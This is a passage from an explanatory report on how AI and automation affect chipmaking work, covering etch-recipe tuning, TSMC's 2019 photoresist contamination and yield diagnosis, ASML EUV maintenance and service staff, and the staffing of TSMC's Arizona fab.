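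For an etch, the equivalent would be a simulator good enough to replace most wafers. Gottscho estimates that a simulated etch costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes, and a neural network trained on such simulations returns a result in about a thousandth of a second. The difficulty is accuracy. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (Wong, 2026) describes models that worked well on simulated electronic devices but gave absurd results for real ones, such as layers metres thick. Adding noise to the training data, or making the model focus on the main patterns, brought the results into a plausible range.

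Researchers can also correct the simulator itself with real measurements. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) does this for another kind of etch, using only a few microscope images because they are expensive. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) found that in the simplest case, two experiments were enough to predict the right deposition time to within 5%. Both methods reduce the number of test wafers but still require some.

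### What a rerun would show

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a rerun of Lam's contest, though it involved no language model. It used Lam's six targets and had a co-author from the company. Its program met the targets in five iterations, compared with 20 for Lam's combined approach and 84 for the engineer. But Gu, Ying and colleagues ran the program on data they had generated themselves and took the other two figures from Lam's paper, so the three methods were not tested on the same simulated etch. The five iterations also exclude the program's earlier training on a model of the machine.

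A fair rerun of the contest would need Lam's proprietary simulator. It would preferably also use new targets, because Gu and colleagues reprinted the engineers' narrowed ranges and a current language model may have been trained on them.

Given how much AI has improved since 2023, a win for a language model would not be very surprising. A model that won could do the rough tuning, where experienced engineers had their clearest advantage, so toolmakers might develop new processes with fewer of them. Its win would not show that it could trace a defect to its cause or service the etcher.

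It also wouldn't settle how well the software works on real equipment. Kanarik expects that the same recipe, run three years apart, would probably give different results because unmeasured conditions will have changed. Data from old processes are therefore of limited use, and each new film or tool needs fresh experiments. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, considers the stakes of using AI agents even higher in chipmaking than in a laboratory, because a bad step in a fab can go unnoticed for so long. A fab would have good reason to keep an engineer checking an agent's recipes even if the agent usually chose better ones than the engineer.

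## Yield troubleshooting: TSMC's contaminated photoresist of 2019

A proven recipe can start to produce bad wafers even if nobody changes it. In January 2019 TSMC noticed unusually low yields at its Fab 14B in Tainan, Taiwan. It traced the problem to a contaminated batch of photoresist. The scrapped wafers cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. AI can now classify defects and draft failure reports in under a minute. Finding an unfamiliar cause is harder, because a fab's records often fit several explanations and someone has to run an experiment to choose between them.

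### The bad batch at Fab 14B

TSMC discovered the problem on 19 January, according to its annual report for 2019. The affected wafers carried 12- and 16-nanometre chips, which were established products because the company was already mass-producing 7-nanometre chips. Even a fab that only repeated an old design would face this kind of fault, because it keeps receiving new batches of chemicals.

TSMC's public explanation gradually became more precise. On 28 January it announced that a chemical shipment had deviated from specification and that it was still investigating, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Says Defective Chemical Disrupted Production For Huawei's and Nvidia's Chips* (2019). The next day it identified the chemical as photoresist. The batch came from a "well-performing" supplier that TSMC had used for years, according to Chang and Hsu's *Sub standard raw materials responsible for low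 yield rate* (2019). On 15 February TSMC (2019) added that the batch contained an abnormally treated component, which had created a foreign polymer (a long-chain molecule that should not have been there).

The estimated damage grew over the same weeks. A TSMC spokesperson first said that not all the affected parts would need scrapping, according to bit-tech (2019). By mid-February the company had decided to scrap more wafers than planned. It expected to recover the $550 million in the second quarter with replacement wafers, and offset some of the first-quarter shortfall by moving other production forward. It eventually booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million), down from a preliminary estimate of NT$6.1 billion reported by Chang, Wu and Huang (2019).

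TSMC never confirmed how many wafers it scrapped. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* (Shilov, 2019) cited media reports of 10,000 to 30,000. These numbers look low, because even with 30,000 wafers, the $550 million in lost revenue comes to more than $18,000 per wafer. If such wafers sold for $6,000 to $8,000, a rough guess, the lost revenue corresponds to about 70,000 to 90,000 wafers.

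TSMC did not announce when it first used the contaminated batch, so it is unclear how long the problem lasted. The company noticed the fault only when finished or nearly finished wafers had lower yields than normal. Since production takes about three months, the fault had probably gone unnoticed for weeks.

### From a yield drop to a cause

TSMC published little about the investigation itself, but engineers usually start by checking that a drop in yield is real, because a faulty tester can make good chips look bad. Then they compare bad wafers with good ones, looking at the pattern of dead chips on each wafer and at the fab's records of which tools it visited, when, and with which recipes and materials. This search for features shared by the bad wafers is known as commonality analysis.

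Engineers are usually left with several possible causes, each of which would produce a different pattern of bad wafers. If a photoresist batch is at fault, bad wafers should come from every coating tool that used it, while wafers coated from other batches should be fine. If an etcher is at fault, the bad wafers should all have passed through it, whichever photoresist they carried. Engineers look for wafers that should be bad under one explanation but fine under another, or process new wafers to create such cases.

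Engineers also examine the damage by cutting through a failed chip with an ion beam, viewing the cross-section under an electron microscope and measuring which elements are present. A laboratory can compare a suspect chemical with a sample from a good batch. Finding a foreign polymer is a strong clue, but engineers still have to show that it causes the failures, for example by coating test wafers with photoresist from both batches.

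A fab has to stop using a suspect tool or material, and find every wafer it may have damaged, before it has confirmed the cause of the problem. TSMC stopped using the photoresist as soon as its investigation had identified the batch, but did not finish assessing the affected wafers until mid-February. The last check is whether yield recovers and stays normal once the suspected cause is removed.

### Two tools with the same record

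An invented example shows why commonality analysis may not be enough. A fab has two etchers, E1 and E2, and two cleaning tools, C1 and C2. Wafers must go from etching to cleaning quickly, so the dispatching software always sends them to the nearest cleaner, which is C1 for wafers from E1 and C2 for wafers from E2.

Of 200 wafers that went through etcher E1 and cleaner C1, 10 have low yields. Of 200 that went through etcher E2 and cleaner C2, 160 do. The low-yield rate is 80% for both E2 and C2 because they handled the same wafers. No analysis of these records can separate the effects of the two tools, even with ten times as many records from the same routes.

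The engineers therefore take 24 similar wafers and send six along each of the four possible routes.

| Etcher | Cleaner | Low yield in past records | Low yield in the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | C1 | 10 of 200 | 0 of 6 |
| E1 | C2 | no wafers | 5 of 6 |
| E2 | C1 | no wafers | 0 of 6 |
| E2 | C2 | 160 of 200 | 5 of 6 |

Cleaner C2 produced 10 bad wafers out of 12, and C1 produced none. The two etchers had five bad wafers each, so the fault is in C2. If only the wafers that went through both E2 and C2 had failed, the engineers would have had to look for a fault that occurs only when the two tools work in sequence.

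The split used up ten wafers. It may also have required weeks of waiting, unless a quick measurement after cleaning could reveal the damage. The engineers still don't know what is wrong inside C2. It could be a worn nozzle, a leaking valve or the chemical in its tank.

### Faults that leave no trace in the data

The contaminated photoresist was hard to trace through production records. A fab can record which batch went into which coating tool, but that record doesn't show a polymer that nobody was testing for. If a batch reaches all the coating tools in the same week, every wafer coated afterwards receives it, so anything else that changed that week could explain the failures equally well. New contaminants are also a problem for programs trained on past defects, which have no labelled examples of the damage.

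Two IBM papers describe other obstacles. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* that wafers take different routes because of rework and varying waits. While engineers are still developing a process, they test many recipes at once, so only one wafer may have gone through a particular combination of conditions. Some tools do not supply detailed sensor readings, and simple correlations between one variable and the defects give only weak clues. Diagnosis across a whole fab therefore still depends heavily on experts analysing each case by hand.

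Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis*, present a program that ranks the steps on a wafer's route by how much damage each probably did. After each step, it estimates the lowest defect density the wafer could still end up with if everything afterwards went as well as possible. A harmless step leaves this estimate unchanged, and a damaging one raises it. The score of step k is

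score(k) = B(k) − B(k − 1)

where B(k) is the best result still possible after step k. If B is 0.20 before a step and 0.35 after it, the step gets a score of 0.15. (The actual program uses the logarithm of the density.)

Idé and Miyaguchi tested the program on the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York. Its predictions correlated with the measured defect densities at 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a simpler model. For two wafers examined in detail, the score jumped where the wafer had waited unusually long at certain tools, and one of these waits was the main suspected cause of that type of defect.

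This helps engineers by shortening the list of steps they have to check. But the correlation measures how well the program predicts the number of defects, and a program can predict that number well while attributing the defects to the wrong step. Idé and Miyaguchi don't report an experiment in which shortening the waits eliminated the defects. The program also relies on basic production records, such as the tool, recipe and time of each step. If those records did not include the photoresist batch, the program could have detected TSMC's problem only indirectly, through the tools and dates involved.

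### Failure reports in 48 seconds

*SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) automates a later part of the work, in which an engineer reviews the images and equipment logs and writes a report. It uses a chain of four AI agents. One classifies the defect in an image and describes it. Another combines that description with equipment logs and the five most similar past cases, then ranks possible causes. The other two rate the severity and suggest corrections, and an ordinary program assembles a PDF. The whole chain takes 48 seconds.

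An engineer can take several hours to do the same review and report. The full analysis, including physically examining samples, takes days to weeks. If it takes two working weeks (80 hours) and SemiFA saves four hours of reporting, the total falls by 5%.

SemiFA was tested most thoroughly on classification. It classified 129 of 140 test images correctly, though it labelled five defective wafers as defect-free. The images were mostly wafer maps, which show where the failed chips lie, and about a third of the full collection was synthetic.

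The test of SemiFA's explanations was much weaker. It covered five cases, with equipment logs that Kaushik wrote by hand from industry experience. Another AI model, GPT-4o, graded the proposed causes from 1 to 5 for how specific, practical and consistent with the evidence they were. The average was 2.74 when SemiFA had only the defect description and 3.60 when it also had the logs and past cases. With the logs alone, it was slightly higher, at 3.73. These grades don't show whether SemiFA found the right cause, because the cases were not real investigations with a confirmed answer.

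In one of Kaushik's sample reports, the failed chips form a ring, and SemiFA's diagnosis is that a coating tool did not properly remove the thick rim of photoresist at the wafer's edge. But the log also contains an electrical alarm from an etcher. Kaushik elsewhere lists this kind of alarm as a sign of uneven etching, which can also produce a ring. The evidence fits both explanations, as it fitted both tools in the invented example.

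SemiFA used a small language model, well behind today's best. A current model might identify the rival explanation and propose splitting wafers into groups to test it. With access to the fab's software, it could order the split and have the automated transport carry it out. The fab would have to trust the model to decide when to sacrifice product, and testing some hypotheses would still require someone to prepare a sample or open a tool. Kaushik recommends that qualified staff review SemiFA's severity ratings and recipe changes before anyone acts on them.

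Other systems have similar limits. *WaferSAGE* (2026) describes a language model that suggests causes from wafer maps. One prompt lists six categories for the type of equipment involved, from lithography to handling. A supplier's bad chemical is not among them, although the model can mention one when it lists specific causes. The grading method checks answers for required keywords, so it rewards agreement with a prepared analysis and can't establish what happened to the wafer.

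*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that also recommends what to test next. In one example, the assistant retrieves a past case of corrosion caused by chlorine and sulphur. To find the source of the contamination, it then suggests cutting into the sample with an ion beam and mapping its elements, both of which someone in the laboratory would have to do.

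Chipmakers use AI for parts of this work, but they have published few measurements of its effect on finding causes. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC reported that it had successfully used deep learning to classify wafer defects, but it did not say how much time this saved. No chipmaker appears to have published a count of new causes that AI found before engineers did.

### Keeping the next bad batch out

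Replacing the bad photoresist stopped the damage, but TSMC also had to make a repeat less likely. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, listed the changes in April 2019, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019). TSMC improved its tests of incoming materials, tightened how suppliers certify their materials, and added monitoring on and off the production line. It also formed a task force to work with suppliers, and required them to use statistical process control in their plants and to analyse their raw materials more thoroughly.

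In March 2021 TSMC opened a materials analysis centre with an automated photoresist analyser, partly to find the causes of abnormal materials faster. The centre screens materials for hazardous substances within 12 hours, down from seven days. This faster screening applies to known hazards, which are easier to look for than an unexpected polymer.

More tests also give diagnostic software more data. If the fab measures each batch of photoresist and links the results to the wafers it coated, a program can detect a bad batch that the older records would not have shown. People still have to decide which properties to measure, and after a new kind of failure they may have to add one that nobody had considered.

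## Tool maintenance: ASML's lithography machines and the engineers who service them

Once engineers have traced bad wafers to a tool, someone still has to open and repair it. For the most complex tools in a fab, that person often works for the company that built them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. It has around 10,000 customer-support employees, none of whom are on a chipmaker's payroll. ASML has shortened some routine maintenance by redesigning its machines, and a robot now does a few scheduled jobs on etchers, but people still have to handle unforeseen faults.

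### Light from tin droplets

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the most advanced scanners of the previous type. No lamp or laser can produce it directly, so a nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a near-vacuum, and a laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second, much stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light, as Bits&Chips explains in *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The latest commercial machines repeat this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

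Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light, so the scanner works in a near-vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The first mirror, the collector, sits just below the plasma, facing up. Tin lands on it as vapour and fine droplets. The laser also heats tin that has built up on the chamber walls, and millimetre-sized drops can melt off and fall onto the mirror. Wherever the tin is more than a few nanometres thick, the mirror reflects almost no EUV light, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (Böwering and Meier, 2020).

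The machine partly cleans itself. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the flying tin. The EUV light also splits some of the hydrogen into reactive atoms, which combine with tin on the mirror to form a gas that the pumps remove. More hydrogen would protect the mirror better but absorb more light, as *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) points out. The reaction is also too slow to remove thick deposits such as fallen drops, and scraping them off can tear the mirror's coating, according to *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017).

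By 2021, a collector mirror lasted 200 billion pulses before its performance dropped by 10%, according to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of an ASML talk. A machine running continuously at 50,000 pulses a second fires that many in about 46 days. It would take 39 days at today's 60,000 pulses a second, and 23 at the 100,000 that ASML demonstrated in 2025. As pulse rates rise, ASML has to keep improving the mirror's protection just to make it last as many days.

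### Changing a collector mirror

When the collector becomes too dim, a crew replaces it. The fab and ASML plan the job in advance because stopping a scanner is expensive. ASML's current mainstream EUV model can expose 220 wafers an hour, so eight hours of downtime means up to 1,760 fewer exposures.

The crew stops the laser and the droplets and lets gas into the chamber to bring it to normal pressure. It then opens the chamber, takes out the collector mirror and fits a clean one, keeping fingerprints and particles off the coating. After closing the chamber, the crew pumps the air out, which takes time, and checks for leaks. Next it restarts the droplets and aligns the laser so that each pulse hits a droplet at the mirror's focus.

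Engineers then have to requalify the scanner for production by measuring the strength and evenness of the light, exposing test wafers, and checking the line widths and the alignment between layers. Meanwhile, the old mirror goes to a workshop for cleaning with dry-ice pellets or chemicals, or for a more thorough refurbishment.

A visitor who toured ASML's factory in 2019 wrote for EUV Litho that crews working on early machines had to take apart a large part of the scanner to reach the mirror. WikiChip Fuse reported in *SEMICON West 2019* that replacing the mirror took just over a day, and that ASML hoped a redesigned chamber would cut this to less than eight hours. ASML listed the shorter time in a presentation that year. None of these accounts gives the crew's size or makes clear whether the eight hours include the test wafers.

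The redesign matters because the job recurs often. A fab that changed the mirror every 46 days would do so about eight times a year. Cutting each swap from 25 hours to eight would reduce the annual total from 200 hours to 64, or from 2.3% of the year to 0.7%.

ASML also eliminated the need to shut down the light source to refill the droplet generator, which supplies the tin. These shutdowns were part of the reason the generator had been a major cause of downtime. The redesigned machine takes solid bars of tin while the chamber stays under vacuum. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021) credits the new chamber and the automated tin supply with improving availability, the share of time a machine is ready to work.

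In 2019 ASML was aiming for 95% availability for its EUV machines. In 2021 their availability ranged from 75% to 95%. ASML is now working to raise availability again with the next generation, called high-NA, whose optics print finer features. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that these machines averaged 84% in July 2026. ASML was targeting 90% for the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. At 84%, a machine is unavailable for about 1,400 hours a year, and at 93% for about 610.

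### Workers missing from the headcount

ASML has around 10,000 customer-support employees out of a total workforce of more than 44,000, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. They include service engineers and specialists who help chipmakers get better results from the machines. That is about three times as many people as work at GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab, and they support only ASML's products. A fab also has etchers, deposition tools, cleaners and measurement tools from other companies, which have their own service engineers.

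ASML sold €8.2 billion of services and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue and 26% more than the year before. The total overstates what chipmakers pay for upkeep because it includes upgrades that make old machines faster. ASML expects this business to grow by more than 30% in 2026, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of ASML's results call.

ASML has more than 6,000 support engineers for more than 4,000 machines, or about three engineers for every two machines, according to its undated recruitment page *Become a customer support engineer*. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 ÷ 40), so if shifts were spread evenly, roughly one engineer would be on duty for every three machines. EUV scanners probably get more attention than average, and older machines less.

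The engineers on duty also rely on colleagues elsewhere. ASML describes the working day of Edison Alameda, an EUV support engineer in Chandler, Arizona, who starts at 7 a.m. by reading the night team's report. When a scanner is down, first-line engineers work on it inside the fab while Alameda studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. Alameda specialises in the parts that position the wafer and mask, while colleagues cover other modules. The local team solves about 95% of problems. For the rest, Alameda turns to ASML's regional support network. The team also draws on knowledge shared by colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe.

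Support staff also install the machines. ASML's *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer* describes a job dedicated to this. The work is growing, as ASML counted 48 EUV machines in its 2025 sales and expects to ship about 65 in 2026, not counting high-NA models.

A chipmaker can take over some of this work. ASML's *EUV System Lead* lists passing know-how to customers among the support organisation's duties. But a fab whose technicians could change a collector would still need clean collectors, spare parts and help with the faults they could not solve. A government that controlled a fab and all its employees might still depend on engineers in other countries, which is why withdrawing those engineers can serve as a sanction.

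### What gets in a robot's way

Toolmakers designed most of the machines now in fabs to be repaired by people. A technician can reach past a pipe, feel whether a connector has clicked into place and notice that a seal looks wrong. A human hand has 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and most robotic hands have fewer, according to Samsung engineer Joel Warner in Semiconductor Engineering. DeukYong Yun of the chip-packaging company Amkor adds that robots would have to work precisely in confined spaces, and that fabs may need new layouts to accommodate them.

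A robot that sheds particles or brushes against a mirror while servicing a lithography machine can cause a worse problem than the one it was meant to fix. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to test a robot on each job before using it on a production tool, and each job may need its own gripper and sequence of movements.

The range of machines increases the number of maintenance jobs. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still working. Some of their electronics are obsolete, and knowledge of the machines is disappearing as experienced engineers retire. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML is redesigning components, recovering old documentation and reverse-engineering some of its own parts. A repair robot trained on today's manuals would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

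Engineers have had little time to learn how the newest machines fail. In September 2026, only ten high-NA scanners were running, at four customers. ASML is applying its experience with earlier EUV machines and working to reduce unusually long stoppages, but some faults will still be new to everyone.

### Diagnosis from a distance

Diagnosis is easier to automate than repair because it relies largely on data. ASML's lithography systems have more than 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move or adjust something). ASML already uses AI to predict some failures and diagnose others, and its engineers use chatbots to search its knowledge base. It is also developing AI agents to find the root causes of faults.

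In early 2026, ASML still considered EUV systems heavily dependent on human expertise, and its engineers checked the AI's conclusions against physical rules. AI has improved considerably since then, so software may soon do much more of Alameda's analysis. Limited access to data could slow this change, because chipmakers treat production information as sensitive.

Better diagnostic software would threaten specialists' jobs before those of first-line engineers, because someone would still have to work at the machine. That person might need less experience, however, if the software could choose the next test and explain each step. Much of the work already follows written procedures. Around 15,000 ASML engineers use more than 90,000 work instructions, which an AI agent now helps keep up to date. Such software would make it easier for a ruler worried about a strike to train replacements, though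 they would still have to be willing to do the work.

### Cleaning without opening the machine

Better self-cleaning could remove some manual jobs. Böwering and Meier tested a way to remove thick tin from a mirror without opening the chamber. They dripped molten tin onto silicon wafers, some of them with a mirror coating, and added a few grains of grey tin, a brittle form of the metal. When they cooled the wafers to between −30 and −45 °C, the ordinary tin also turned grey, and in 12 to 17 hours it crumbled and came loose. When they cooled them to about −120 °C, the drops came off whole because the tin and the wafer shrank by different amounts.

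These were laboratory samples up to six inches across, much smaller than a collector. The grey-tin method also takes longer than ASML's eight-hour swap, and something still has to carry the loose pieces away. The method would be most useful if it let a fab avoid a swap completely, including pumping the chamber down and fitting another mirror.

### Dextro and the scheduled job

In December 2024 Lam Research introduced Dextro, a maintenance robot it had already put into a customer's fab. Dextro is a mobile unit with one arm and interchangeable tools for three kinds of maintenance task (Tom's Hardware, *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*). A human operator controls it as it cleans etch chambers and replaces parts that wear out (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*).

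The published performance figures are Lam's own. Lam claims that Dextro installs parts more than twice as accurately as a person working by hand and repeats its movements to within less than a micrometre, according to Electronics360's *Lam launches first wafer fab maintenance cobot* (2024). Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, has said that such robots make tools perform more alike and keep them available for longer. Lam has not given a number for its deployments. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, reports only that "multiple" advanced fabs have the robot.

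If technicians fit the same type of ring slightly differently in two etchers, the etchers may produce different results, and an engineer may have to adjust a recipe to compensate. A robot that places the ring identically every time saves some process tuning as well as some manual labour.

But when Lam's Dextro robot does a repair, someone has already decided which part to replace, where it goes and in what order to do the work. With an unforeseen fault, someone must make those decisions first. If an EUV source dims, for example, the cause may be tin on the collector mirror, a misaligned laser or droplets arriving irregularly. Replacing the mirror, however precisely, would waste hours if the laser were at fault. Even after a correct diagnosis, a screw may stick or an opened cover may reveal other damage, and the repair then requires steps outside the robot's set sequence. Nothing Lam has published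 about Dextro shows it handling such a case unaided.

Automating scheduled work would therefore cut staff by a smaller proportion than it cuts working hours. At 4.2 people per post, a fab with five groups of tools, each needing a different specialist on site at all times, would need 21 specialists. If robots took over all the planned maintenance, the specialists might spend most of their shifts waiting, but the fab could not send them home without accepting longer breakdowns. It could reduce the number it needs by training each person to cover several groups or by relying more on remote experts, although people who no longer did the routine jobs would get less practice with the machines.

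Toolmakers could change more by designing machines for robots to service. Lam is working on equipment that maintains itself, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. But existing tools will stay in use for decades after that change. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so even if every new tool were suited to robots, fabs would keep using many that were built for people to service.

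## TSMC in Arizona: staffing a new fab, 2020 to 2026

A company that builds a fab in a new place has to bring in or train people who know its machines before it can make chips there. TSMC announced its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020 and reached high-volume production in late 2024. It sent American recruits to Taiwan for up to 18 months and moved hundreds of Taiwanese employees to Phoenix. The project's best-known delay concerned the people who install tools, not those who run them, and a later delay had more to do with subsidies and customers, although the project is often cited as an example of America's shortage of chip workers.

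### From one fab to five

On 15 May 2020, TSMC announced plans for a single $12 billion fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC, 2020). Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024. Builders began work in April 2021, the same month that TSMC welcomed its first 250 or so recruits, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees* (2021). In December 2022, TSMC announced a second fab, which would make 3-nanometre chips from 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The first would now make 4-nanometre chips instead of the 5-nanometre ones originally planned.

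TSMC later postponed both fabs. The first has produced chips in high volume since late 2024 and is making more than 100 million for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits while still increasing its output. In the same month, the US Department of Commerce (2026) announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026.

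TSMC expects the expanded site to have more than 18,000 on-site employees, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). That is 11 times the number in the 2020 plan, but the investment is 22 times as large.

| Plan | Investment | Expected jobs | Jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fab (2020) | $12 billion | 1,600 | 133 |
| Two fabs (2022) | $40 billion | 4,500 | 113 |
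| Three fabs (2024) | $65 billion | 6,000 | 92 |
| Whole site (2026) | $265 billion | 18,000 | 68 |

The figure for two fabs comes from KTAR News' *TSMC delays start of Phoenix chip factory production, citing skilled worker shortage* (2023), and the figure for three comes from TSMC. Texas Instruments expected about 330 jobs per billion dollars in 2003, so the decline has continued. Inflation and more expensive tools again explain part of the decline. The last row is harder to compare because it covers the whole site, including packaging plants and a research centre, and the 18,000 may include suppliers' employees.

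The forecasts for individual fabs were not very reliable. The first fab employed 3,000 people when it began production, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix*, almost twice the number announced in 2020. Some of these employees may have been preparing for the second fab.

### The missing installers

A new fab needs three kinds of workers, roughly in sequence. Construction workers put up the building and its main pipes and cables. Installation crews move the tools in and connect them to gas, chemical, vacuum and power lines, and the toolmakers' engineers help get them working. Technicians and engineers then run the fab. A region can have plenty of one kind of worker and very few of another.

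In a call with investors on 20 July, TSMC (2023) postponed production at the first fab to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, explained that the project had reached the stage of installing its most advanced equipment but had too few workers with the expertise to do so. TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan for a short period to train the local workers.

*TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was negotiating with the US government over faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. About 12,000 people were working on the site every day, so the engineers would have added about 4% to the workforce there. If TSMC's explanation was right, a shortage of a few hundred specialists was delaying the project.

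The building unions rejected that explanation. Aaron Butler, head of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, called blaming American workers "as offensive to American workers as it is inaccurate", according to Taipei Times (2023). Construction Dive reported that Butler suggested TSMC was looking to save money by hiring foreigners.

Part of the disagreement may have been over who counts as an installer. Electricians and pipefitters work on the building and also connect the tools. Karsten and Koslosky cite reports that projects in Arizona and Ohio ran late because too few workers in these trades had cleanroom experience. An electrician who has wired office blocks for 20 years may never have worked in a cleanroom. Butler could therefore be right that Arizona had many skilled tradespeople, and Liu could also be right that too few of them had connected tools in a cleanroom.

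The two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. The council would recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors, and TSMC would help develop the unions' training programmes. TSMC also promised to share safety records and to meet the council every quarter, with one meeting a year to forecast how many workers it would need. It would focus on hiring locally, but it and its suppliers could still bring in foreign workers with specialised experience. This let TSMC keep using Taiwanese specialists, while the rest of the agreement depended on the unions being able to supply or train most of the workforce.

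### The second fab's delay

On 18 January 2024 Liu postponed the second fab, whose building was already under construction, from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. When an analyst asked about the new schedule, Liu said that the choice of technology depended partly on how much support the US government would provide, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He added that customer demand determines what most overseas fabs make and when.

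Construction Dive also blamed this delay on a shortage of skilled workers, but Liu did not mention one in his answer about the second fab. On the same call, Liu reported strong progress in installing equipment at the first fab and confirmed that it would start production in the first half of 2025, according to Insider Monkey.

The first fab then beat that date. It began high-volume production in late 2024, the year TSMC had named in 2020, although the original plan was for a less advanced process. The technicians from Taiwan may have solved a real problem quickly, or TSMC may have overstated the delay in 2023. Records of unfilled installation jobs, or of the wages offered for them, would help show which is true, but TSMC has not published any.

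TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025. It planned to start moving in tools in the fourth quarter of 2026 and is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, so it allowed roughly two years after finishing the building to install the equipment, get the line to make good chips consistently and have customers approve their designs on it.

### How the knowledge moved

Neither delay was officially due to a shortage of people to run the fab. TSMC had started training its staff early. Jefferson Patz, one of its first Arizona hires in 2021, spent more than a year training in Taiwan before the fab opened, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). Gordon put the longest training periods for engineers at 18 months. These recruits could work on a running production line, with real alarms and faulty tools, while their own fab was still under construction.

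TSMC also moved experienced people from Taiwan to Arizona. Rest of World, an online magazine, reported that the company relocated hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families over two years. Some arrived to find the plant still under construction.

When the Arizona operation had about 2,200 employees, roughly half came from Taiwan, according to 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times. That figure doesn't show how many held visas. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC expected the American share to grow as it built more of the site. There appears to be no later public figure to check this against. If the number from Taiwan had stayed at 1,100 while the workforce grew to 3,000, the Taiwanese share would have fallen to about 37%, but TSMC may have brought over more people.

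Local training began later and will matter more for the next fabs. TSMC started its technician apprenticeships in 2024, and a process technician's takes 20 to 24 months, so nobody could have completed one before the first fab reached high-volume production. The company took on 16 interns in 2023 and nearly 200 in 2025. It now hires most of its engineers from Arizona State University, which has added microelectronics courses and is building a research centre for manufacturing and packaging. Graduates still have much to learn on the job, but they can now learn it from colleagues in Phoenix as well as in Taiwan.

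Classroom training can do little alone, as the shortest course shows. In 2022 TSMC, Intel and the Maricopa community colleges began offering Quick Start, which teaches cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools in 40 hours over ten days. More than 900 people completed it. But Karsten and Koslosky found that a sizable share of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work, because employers had slowed their hiring and had told the colleges little about their near-term needs. Arizona could therefore have too many beginners while TSMC was short of experienced installers.

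### Yield in Phoenix and Taiwan

The best evidence that the transfer worked is the fab's yield, the share of its chips that are usable. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's US division, told a webinar that yield in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to a participant cited by Fortune (2024). Rose Castanares, president of TSMC Arizona, made the slightly weaker claim to AZ Big Media that yield, quality and reliability had matched those of the "mother fab" in Taiwan from the first batch.

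Neither executive gave the yield itself, so the 4-point difference is hard to interpret. Under the simple yield formula, a rise from 90% to 94% means 41% fewer fatal defects per chip, but a rise from 60% to 64% means only 13% fewer. Cassidy was describing early production, before the fab had to maintain its yield at high volume. Both executives had an interest in reporting good news, but the fab's later profits and Apple's large orders make it unlikely that yields were poor.

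TSMC could start its Phoenix fab with recipes and procedures that already worked elsewhere, as Intel does by deliberately making its fabs alike. Castanares credited the result to experts from Taiwan working with an adaptable local workforce. The new employees had to reproduce a known process and recognise when it was going wrong, which is easier than inventing one. Their success is evidence that American workers can run a leading-edge fab, but it does not show how well the Phoenix team could have done without its Taiwanese members.

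### Pay, hours and management

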